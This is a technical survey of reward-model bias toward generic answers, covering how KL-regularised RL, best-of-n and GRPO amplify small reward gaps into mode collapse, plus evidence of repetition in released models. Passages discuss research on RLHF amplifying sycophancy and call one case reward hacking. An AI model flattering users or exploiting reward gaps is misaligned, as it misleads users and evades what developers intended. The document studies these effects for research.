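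They also argue that scores from different prompts have no common scale, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix a zero point for each prompt. When two answers' average scores are compared, differences in zero point cancel if both averages use the same prompts with the same weights, but not if each answer is averaged over its own set of prompts.

Real scores rarely vary as much as those in the example. With the three fitness prompts, the plain average of the gaps is also 1.5. The average is therefore imperfect but can still be a useful estimate, which matters for methods that subtract an answer's average across prompts from its reward during policy training.

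### Training on pairs that need the prompt

Mao and colleagues use the split to decide which pairs to train on. For each pair, they subtract the rejected answer's prompt-free score from the chosen one's. If this gap is below a threshold, the pair goes into the next update. Otherwise it returns to the dataset, where the algorithm can draw it again a limited number of times. The algorithm sets the threshold by sorting each batch of gaps into a low and a high cluster, then smoothing the boundary between them over successive steps.

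If a rater chose S for the nurse, the prompt-free gap is −1.5, so the algorithm uses the pair at once. To fit that choice, the reward model must either respond more to the prompt or reduce G's general lead. If the rater chose G, the gap is +1.5 and the algorithm holds the pair back, because training on it might only widen G's lead. A careless choice can also produce a negative gap, so the algorithm may prioritize raters' mistakes.

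Prioritising pairs was tested on two datasets constructed from SHP, a public preference dataset, using a reward model with 1 billion parameters. In the first dataset, the longer answer had won 80% of the pairs, and ordinary training quickly produced a reward model that favoured longer answers. It scored 50.6% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank the better of two answers first. Prioritising pairs raised the score to 55.8%.

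For the second dataset, Mao and colleagues took a random half of SHP and added an altered copy of each pair. In the copy, they added an instruction to make the answer as long or as short as possible, whichever favoured the rejected answer, and reversed the label. The same answers now appeared under different prompts with opposite labels, so the model should have needed the prompt to predict the labels. The prompt-free part still dominated after ordinary training, and the model scored 46.4%, compared with 52.0% when trained on the original pairs alone. Prioritising pairs raised the score to 51.6%. Contradictory examples therefore don't guarantee that a reward model will learn to use the prompt, at least at this size.

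The gains were larger on 300,000 ordinary preference pairs. Average RewardBench accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, and from 66% to 75% for one based on Mistral 7B. RRM, a rival method that adds mismatched prompts and answers to the training data, reached 77% and 70%. Standard deviations over three runs were between 1 and 3 points.

The improved reward models also selected better answers. In a best-of-32 test on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers with GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.8% to 44.7%, while RRM reached 41.1%. Neither benchmark measures whether an answer would suit other prompts equally well, so these results are only indirect evidence that the method would help against generic answers.

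### Deleting the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the input to reward models for mathematics. This generally changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution or changing the numbers in the question did. These models learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect instead of from preferences, so the results may not carry over to advice or stories.

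Hiding the question from the reward model made little difference to which solutions it selected. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model chose one. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 64.4% without selection, 66.5% when the reward model saw the question, and 66.1% when it didn't.

Giving the reward model the wrong question did much more damage in another experiment, where a 1-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each problem and an 8-billion-parameter reward model chose among them. Selection raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%. Deleting the question reduced accuracy to 32.2%. Shuffling questions between problems reduced it to 24.0%, slightly worse than no selection, so the reward model clearly did use the question when it had one.

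Deleting the prompt may do less harm because a worked solution often reveals most of the problem. The same is partly true of advice. A reader could guess from S alone that the person who asked works nights, whereas G could answer hundreds of different questions.

### Recovering the prompt from the answer

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn this into a training signal. They trained a decoder to recover the prompt's intent from an answer by predicting the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning inside Llama 3 8B. They trained it on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them by different language models. Tone and length vary among the four answers, so the decoder does best by relying on what they share, which should mostly be the prompt's intent.

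If $e(x)$ is the prompt's embedding and $\hat e(y)$ is the decoder's guess from the answer, the error is $s(x,y) = \lVert \hat e(y) - e(x) \rVert^2$. Lu and colleagues add it to the reward model's loss:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + k\,\big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

In theory, this has the same effect as subtracting $k\,s(x,y)$ from the score that ordinary training would produce. If G's penalty is 0.5 larger than S's because G reveals less about the nurse's question, G's lead of 0.4 becomes a deficit of 0.1.

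The published settings suggest a blunter effect. For the larger of two reward models, $k$ was 64,000, and the extra term was switched off only when the chosen answer's error exceeded the rejected one's by more than 0.005, which happened in about 7% of pairs. If both figures are on the same scale, the term would reach almost 320 just below that limit and far outweigh the scores. Training would then ignore most pairs in which the chosen answer had the larger error and apply at full strength to pairs in which it had the smaller error.

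Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 human-preferred answers, each paired with a rewrite that was either longer or more sycophantic. The original had the smaller error 87.7% of the time, or 79.3% without the three extra answers per prompt. But when preferred answers were paired with ones people had rejected, the preferred answer had the smaller error only 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder adds information that the preference labels lack. It also means that the error is a poor measure of overall quality. And since the rewrites kept the original content, the 87.7% shows that the decoder usually penalizes padding and flattery, which is easier than telling a specific plan from a generic one.

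Adding the signal raised the 9-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM. A 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, below RRM's 75.5%. In best-of-8 selection on AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94%. The raw win rate stayed at 40.99%, so the improvement came from selecting answers that won equally often but were about 3% shorter.

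In a more direct test of whether reward models use the prompt, Lu and colleagues lengthened helpful answers in two ways, one faithful to the question and one that drifted slightly off-topic. The ordinary reward model scored the faithful version higher only 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, while the one trained with the decoder did so 64.2% of the time.

A policy might learn to exploit the decoder by opening with "Since you work night shifts" and then giving the advice in G. The prompt would then be easy to recover, but the plan would be no more useful. Lu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that the signal may favour answers that are on-topic but false.

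### What should stay prompt-free

Some qualities are good on almost every prompt, so a large prompt-free gap can be legitimate, although Mao and colleagues regard it as prejudice. Suppose one copy of S is clearly written, another is full of grammatical errors, and the clear copy scores 1 point higher whatever the prompt. The whole lead is prompt-free, so removing the prompt-free part of the score would leave the two copies tied. Mao and colleagues only change which pairs the reward model trains on. They advise against using the prompt-related part as the score, because a real reward model's score may not divide neatly into a sum of the two parts.

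Length is harder to correct for because some prompts need long answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) describes a method that reduces the information a score carries about chosen features, such as length, sycophancy and format, but it also notes that people often prefer longer answers because they are more detailed. The reward for length should depend on the prompt, since a detailed medical question may need a page, while a request for the name of a capital city needs one word.

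Some generic answers are correct. The same refusal can suit thousands of dangerous requests while containing little information about any one of them. Lu and colleagues found that penalising answers for being this generic could make a reward model worse on safety, so they switch the penalty off when the preferred answer looks much less relevant than the rejected one.

Prompt-free rewards for grammar and clarity don't favour G over S, because a plan built around night shifts can be as clear as any other. The prompt-free reward can favour G when it depends on the advice itself. If "start small" scores well under every fitness question and "train on your days off" scores well only under the nurse's, the reward model has to give her prompt enough weight to offset the higher prompt-free reward for "start small".

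## How optimisation turns a small reward advantage into sameness

Suppose a reward model scores generic answers 0.3 points above specific ones. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead means raters chose the generic answer about 57% of the time. A policy trained on these scores can still end up giving generic answers 99% of the time, because training raises the average score rather than reproducing the raters' 57/43 split. The average is highest when the policy always gives the higher-scoring answer, and only the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves towards that.

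### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, the objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. To find the policy that maximises it, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

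$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as a prior belief about good answers and the reward as evidence that updates it. They also point out that maximising the score without the penalty necessarily collapses the distribution.

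For any two answers, Z cancels, which leaves

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Training therefore adds the score gap, divided by β, to the initial log-odds between the two answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so the log-odds change by 10 to 100 times the gap.

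Suppose the reference model gives the nurse a generic answer 20% of the time and a specific one 80% of the time, and every generic answer earns a reward 0.3 higher than every specific one. The log-odds of a generic answer start at ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. At β = 0.1, training adds 0.3/0.1 = 3, which raises the log-odds to 1.61 and the probability to 83%. At β = 0.05, it adds 6, and the probability rises to 99%. The two kinds of answer would be equally likely at a β of about 0.22.

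At β = 0.05, the near-total shift to generic answers raises the average score by only 0.24 points. This still increases the objective because the penalty is about 0.08.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a more extreme case. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1, at β = 0.001 the higher-scoring answer becomes more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as the other. They conclude that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers have set, so better optimisation can't prevent it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but the proof shows only that every answer keeps a probability above zero. An answer that no user will ever see, with odds of one in 10<sup>43</sup>, still meets that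 condition.

### Typicality bias sharpens the reference model

In Zhang and colleagues' model of typicality bias, part of the reward is itself a log-probability, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. Dividing by β and exponentiating turns this term into a power of the base model's probability. If the reference model is close to the base model, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

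An exponent above 1 shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones, even when all are equally good. This has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a lower temperature, except that training builds the change into the policy.

For whole answers of 100 tokens, Zhang and colleagues' estimate of α comes to about 0.0057, so at β = 0.05 the exponent is 1.11. Even this small increase above 1 can have a large effect, because log-probabilities of whole answers differ by large amounts. In the earlier example, G's log-probability was 70 higher than S's, so the extra 0.11 in the exponent adds about 8 to the log-odds of G over S. This makes G about 3,000 times more likely relative to S than it was in the reference model.

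### From a 60% majority to 98%

The same arithmetic applies to disagreement between people. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a share $p$ of the population prefers the first. The Bradley–Terry scores that fit these votes differ by $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Putting that gap into the log-odds formula gives the result that Slocum and colleagues prove:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p(y)^{1/\beta},$$

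where $p(y)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$. At β = 0.1 the policy raises each share to the tenth power. If the reference model is indifferent between the answers, a 60/40 split becomes 1.5<sup>10</sup> to 1, or about 98/2. At β = 0.05 the minority's answer appears about three times in 10,000. Only at β = 1 would the policy match the population.

With more than two answers, the scores follow Borda counts, and the winner need not have majority support. In the example of the shift workers, new parents and retired runners, G scored ln 2 higher than each tailored plan. If the reference model gives each of the four answers a 25% chance, then training at β = 0.1 multiplies G's odds against each plan by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, and G's share becomes 99.7%. If everyone rates G at 6, average satisfaction rises from 5.25 to 6. If everyone rates it at 4, the votes and the trained policy are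 the same, but average satisfaction falls from 4.75 to 4. This second case is reward hacking even in the narrow sense, although everyone voted honestly.

Amplifying the majority is useful if the minority votes are mistakes. When 60% of raters pick the better answer and 40% pick the worse one by mistake, a policy that gives the better answer 98% of the time has averaged out their errors. Slocum and colleagues accept this point. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their training dataset, and the paper cites work that attributes much of that disagreement to random noise. But a dataset of anonymous choices looks the same whether the 40% made a mistake or wanted something else, and the formula treats both cases alike.

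Slocum and colleagues attribute the collapse to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising the average score and describes the penalty as only opposing it. The formula supports the second account, since a larger β always moves the policy back towards the reference model. However, a narrower criticism from Slocum and colleagues still holds. The negative KL divergence is the sum of the policy's entropy, which rewards variety, and a term that rewards answers with high probability under the reference model. Because β weights both terms, a developer can't strengthen the first without also strengthening the second.

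### When training amplifies a trait

So far, every generic answer has had the same reward advantage. In practice, the scores of generic and specific answers overlap, and it isn't obvious which kind will gain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a rule that determines this. The paper is about sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the derivation applies to any trait.

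Let $g(x,y)$ measure the trait, for instance 1 for a generic answer and 0 for a specific one. Under the optimal policy, the average of $g$ is the reference model's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by $Z$. Subtracting the reference model's average of $g$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g(x,y),\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big).$$

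(Shapira and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.) Training amplifies a trait exactly when, among the reference model's own answers, the trait goes together with a high exponentiated score. For a yes-or-no trait with starting share $p$, this becomes

$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among answers with and without the trait. In the nurse's case at β = 0.1, $m_1$ is 20.1 times $m_0$. With $m_0$ set to 1, $Z$ is 4.82 and the change is 0.16 × 19.1 / 4.82, or 0.63, which takes the share from 20% to 83% as before. The factor $p(1-p)$ also shows that training has little to amplify if the reference model almost never gives generic answers.

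When β is large, the exponential is nearly a straight line, so generic answers gain share if their mean score is higher. When β is small, the highest scores dominate, and generic answers can lose share despite a higher mean. Suppose 20% of answers are generic and all score 1.0, while nine in ten specific answers score 0.7 and the remaining tenth score 1.6. Generic answers have the higher mean, 1.0 against 0.79. Their share rises to 23% at β = 1 but falls to 0.6% at β = 0.1, because almost all the probability goes to the few specific answers that score 1.6. A reward model that reliably gives excellent specific answers very high scores could therefore counteract its own mild preference for generic ones. A small β can also favour generic answers, if the reward model gives very high scores to a few polished but empty ones.

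Best-of-n sampling selects only by rank, so the size of the reward advantage doesn't matter. If every generic answer outscores every specific one, even slightly, best-of-16 returns a generic answer whenever at least one of the 16 is generic. If 20% of sampled answers are generic, that happens 97% of the time.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's scores can have a similar effect. In a large group where 20% of answers are generic and scores don't otherwise vary, it turns any scoring lead for the generic answers, however small, into a gap of 2.5 in advantage. The KL penalty is a separate term in GRPO's loss, so the division doesn't rescale it to match. Other variation in the scores makes the standard deviation larger and the effect weaker.

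Shapira and colleagues tested their rule on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing replies had the higher mean score. As n grew, best-of-n selection made replies more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. They measured the gap in mean score on another model's replies, so the result doesn't depend on sampling from the policy itself. The same test would work for genericness, with 64 generic and 64 specific answers to each prompt.

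### Changing the direction of the KL penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$, averages over the policy's answers. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi)$, averages over the reference model's answers, and it grows without limit if the policy stops giving an answer that the reference model sometimes gives. Textbooks therefore describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering", so a developer might expect forward KL to preserve variety.

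GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this expectation comes from a different problem. The textbook contrast appears when someone fits a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a fixed target with several peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit almost any target, so in reward training what matters is the target itself, and the penalty helps to define it. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

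$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)},$$

where Λ is a number above the highest score, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. As β shrinks, Λ has to move down towards the highest score to keep the total at 1, and the answer with that score takes most of the probability. For the example with a 20% starting share and a lead of 0.3, the two optima compare as follows.

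| β | Generic share, reverse KL | Generic share, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 87% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 97% |

The forward KL penalty slows the takeover by top-scoring answers but doesn't prevent it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) explains why with a bound. Under forward KL, the total probability of the lower-scoring answers is at most β times their starting share, divided by the score gap. In the example, the bound is 0.8β/0.3, or 13% at β = 0.05. The bound shrinks in proportion to β, whereas under reverse KL the remaining probability shrinks exponentially in 1/β.

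This difference may be why researchers disagree about the penalty's importance. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call it important but neglected for preserving variety when models train on answers that a program can check. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that forward KL did worse than reverse KL in a mathematics experiment, probably because it kept the policy's entropy higher than was useful. That extra entropy might be an advantage for stories. Neither direction guarantees variety, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, but at commonly used values of β the choice can determine whether specific answers appear once in eight tries or once in a hundred.

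When two answers have equal scores, both formulas keep their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model rarely produces plans for night workers, giving such plans the same score as G will not make them more common relative to G.

### How closely real training follows the formula

The formulas describe a perfectly trained policy. In a toy experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. The optimal policy would have kept the original model's odds, so a run that never outputs 2 has probably collapsed further than the objective requires. Chance could cause this, because an answer that a few early updates happen to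 favour appears more often and so receives more of the later updates.

In one experiment on open-ended requests, real training stopped well short of collapse. Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been through post-training, was trained on real user prompts with a learned reward model. GRPO raised the average training score from 10.9 to 14.8. A measure of variety in meaning fell 12%, from 0.220 to 0.193. The number of distinct kinds of answer to a prompt barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, and the variety of phrasing increased. One possible reason is that training ended before the policy reached the optimum. Another is that earlier stages had already removed much of the variety that reward training could have removed.

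### Sameness in released models

The largest survey of repetition in released models is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It tested more than 70 models, and describes 25 in detail, using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings and measured the similarity of every pair, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, even though the sampling settings allowed plenty of randomness.

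Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 0.8 similarity threshold means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with randomly paired answers, whose similarity was only 0.1–0.2, though they describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Any two product descriptions of an iPhone case will share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, and 20–32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. This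 suggests that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, but not all of it, because the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither group collected human answers to the same prompts, so it is unclear how much more repetitive the models are than a group of people.

The critics' own data still show heavy concentration. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. For 43 older models from the original study, 90.2% of answers did. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so answers to other requests would probably be less concentrated.

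Jiang and colleagues don't identify the cause, which could be shared training text, synthetic data from other models or preference training. They also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores tracked human ratings less well among answers of similar quality and among answers that raters disagreed about. Some of the reward gaps that optimisation exaggerates therefore don't correspond to any difference in how much people like the answers.

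### Which stage of training removes the variety

Karouzos and colleagues compared successive versions of Olmo 3 to separate the effect of reward training from that of earlier stages, which surveys of finished models can't do. The table shows how the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's figure, averaged over 15 tasks. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model and has the same optimum as KL-penalised reward training.

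| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to its fine-tuning data, 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models. The direct-answer version started from the fine-tuned reasoning model and was trained further on answers from a wider range of sources. It recovered some of the lost variety, which left more for DPO to remove. Turning off the written reasoning didn't bring variety back, so the reasoning format doesn't cause the narrowing.

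The reinforcement learning stage is weak evidence about reward models because it used rewards that a program or a fixed check could verify, and it had no KL penalty. Models that went through this stage alone, with no fine-tuning or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety. But an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so people would have little reason to use them for creative work. Of these figures, the 23% loss under DPO comes closest to measuring what the formula predicts. It is substantial but smaller than the loss from supervised fine-tuning in either version.

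### Models that vary too much, and sameness that helps

A model can have less variety than its base model and still have enough. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people. It uses the collision ratio, which is the chance that two of a model's answers match, divided by the chance that two human answers match. A ratio above 1 means that the model is more repetitive than people are. Three of the four models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. On programming tasks, where the ratio was based on structural similarity instead of exact matches, it ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model varied more than human programmers did. Fine-tuning on more human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

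This result concerns supervised fine-tuning, where the target is the distribution of human answers, so more data and better training bring the model closer to human variety. In reward training, better training brings the policy closer to a different target, π\*, which may be far narrower than human writing. The two findings are compatible and suggest that the choice of target matters more than any general tendency of language models to repeat themselves.

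Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so training had mostly removed wrong programs. On mathematics problems, 57–64% remained, and on instructions with strict format rules, 83% remained, so training had also narrowed the range of correct answers on these tasks. The same comparison isn't possible for advice or fiction, because no test identifies which of the lost answers were bad.

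Even when a question has one correct answer, sameness helps only if the repeated answer is the correct one. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models kept converging on the misconception.

### Losing variety and losing specificity

A policy's variety and the specificity of its answers can move in opposite directions. In the nurse's example at β = 0.1, the generic share rises from 20% to 83%, so most of the answers now ignore her shifts. Suppose a researcher sorts the answers into generic and specific, and computes the effective number of kinds as one divided by the chance that two answers are of the same kind. This number falls only from 1.47 to 1.38, because an 83/17 split is nearly as varied as a 20/80 split.

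If the reward model instead gives specific answers the 0.3 lead, their share rises from 80% to 99% and the effective number of kinds falls to 1.02. The nurse is better off, even though almost all the variety between kinds is gone. Optimisation amplifies whatever lead the reward model gives, so it produces generic answers only where the reward model already favours them.

*Artificial Hivemind* and Karouzos et al. measured repetition, which is a loss of variety. A request for a metaphor about time contains nothing about the user, so a river metaphor may be stale but can't be a bad fit for that user. To detect a loss of specificity, a researcher has to change part of the request and see whether the answer changes too.

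Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which each option reflects one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, making 12 runs. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. At intervals they asked new questions, once neutrally and once with an instruction to answer from a stated perspective. These questions included two areas of life, work and family, that never appeared in training.

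Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. As training continued, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made this decline larger after the same number of steps. The decline also appeared in free-form answers, but later.

Dierking and colleagues think a narrow default may be useful when the model knows nothing about the user. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat by default, as long as it switches once the user mentions being vegan. Similarly, giving G to everyone who types only "How do I get fit?" does little harm if the model gives S once it learns about the night shifts. The experiment is only indirect evidence about the night-shift case because its training signal was deliberately one-sided, unlike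 the mixture of aims in a commercial model. Its test instructions also explicitly stated which perspective to take, whereas the nurse only mentions a fact about her work.

When a model failed to follow an instruction, it had usually also lost the ability to tell which option matched the instruction. In a small share of failures, the model could still recognise the matching option but didn't choose it. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability to adapt, but left the new default mostly in place.

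## Subtracting a baseline from the reward

Researchers often try to remedy generic answers by subtracting a baseline from the score before the policy trains on it. Two kinds of baseline are used, with very different effects. A per-prompt baseline is the same number for every answer to a prompt. It makes training less noisy but leaves G ahead of S. A baseline that depends on the answer, such as the average score the same answer would get under other prompts, can put S ahead.

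### Why a per-prompt baseline can't change the winner

Policy-gradient training multiplies each answer's reward by $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ and averages over the policy's answers. Subtracting a per-prompt baseline $b(x)$ from the reward takes the following amount off that average:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[b(x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] &= b(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \\
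&= b(x)\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla 1 = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update, because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1 and their sum therefore has zero gradient. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), the baseline can even be random, as long as it is independent of the answer being scored once the prompt is fixed. The optimal policy doesn't change either, because the factor $e^{-b(x)/\beta}$ appears in both every answer's weight and $Z(x)$, so it cancels.

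Subtracting a baseline changes how noisy the updates are. Suppose the policy gives the nurse G or S with equal probability, their scores are 1.2 and 0.8, and training adjusts only the log-odds of G. Then $\nabla \log \pi$ is +0.5 for G and −0.5 for S. Without a baseline, an update based on one answer is +0.6 if the policy wrote G and −0.4 if it wrote S, which averages to +0.1. With a baseline of 1.0, the update is +0.1 in both cases, so the noise is gone and the policy moves steadily towards G. A badly chosen baseline makes the noise worse. With a baseline of 5, the updates are −1.9 for G and +2.1 for S, which still average +0.1.

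The cancellation is exact only if the training software weights answers correctly. Han and Hu note that the program that generates answers often assigns them slightly different probabilities from the program that trains the policy. Developers correct for this by multiplying each update by the ratio of the two probabilities, and usually limit how large or small that ratio can be. This limit stops the weighted gradients from averaging to zero, so adding a constant to the rewards can shift the expected update. There is no obvious reason why this shift would favour specific answers over generic ones.

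### GRPO's group mean and standard deviation

GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers as its per-prompt baseline. This seems to break the independence condition, because each answer's own score is part of the average. Han and Hu show that the consequence is harmless. Let $\bar r$ be the mean of all $n$ scores and $\bar r_{-i}$ the mean of the scores other than $r_i$. Then

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\big(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\big).$$

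The leave-one-out mean on the right is a valid baseline, so using the full group mean only shrinks every update by the same factor, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets. In the earlier group of four answers, with scores of 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the best answer is 0.3 above the group mean and 0.4 above the mean of the other three.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ is a different operation, because it rescales the gaps between answers but not the KL penalty:

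$$\frac{r}{\sigma} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big(r - \beta\sigma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big).$$

For the nurse's prompt, σ is about 0.22. A β of 0.05 therefore acts like a β of 0.011 while the scores keep that spread, and the prompt gets about 4.5 times as much weight in the update as it would without the division. The order of the answers stays the same, so G is still ahead. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by σ.

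If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which describes GRPO with rubric scores for open-ended requests, adds a small constant to the standard deviation so that the formula doesn't divide by zero. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a rubric judge often gave full marks to every answer in a group, so only length penalties and other reward terms separated them. Answers with equal marks can still differ in quality. The mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.40 when the researchers had 4,096 answers regraded with checks on the evidence and instructions not to reward mere claims of correctness.

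A group can also contain only slightly different versions of G. If four versions score 1.20, 1.20, 1.20 and 1.22, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the best answer got in the original group, where the scores were at least ten times as far apart. The policy then learns to prefer one wording of G over another, but learns nothing about S, because S isn't in the group. If the policy writes S only 1% of the time, a group of eight contains it about 8% of the time and a group of 64 about 47%. So correcting the reward to favour S may have little effect on a policy that has already collapsed.

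### Contrastive rewards

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known use of a per-prompt baseline. Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers had a supervised fine-tuned model write up to five answers to each prompt, and scored them with the reward model. During PPO training, they subtracted the average of these scores from the reward of each new answer. They describe the result as a reward for improving on what the model could already do. But the average is fixed for each prompt, so by the algebra above, subtracting it can't turn a preference for G into a preference for S.

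Shen and colleagues nevertheless report sizeable gains over ordinary PPO with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders, and three human annotators decided the cases where the result was a tie or changed with the order. The contrastive version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 17.7 percentage points on harmlessness, 28 on summaries and 6.1 on a second safety dataset. On helpfulness, the gap was 23.0 points in the main results and 18.5 in a later breakdown. Three of the four comparisons used only 100 prompts each, which implies standard errors of roughly 7 to 9 points.

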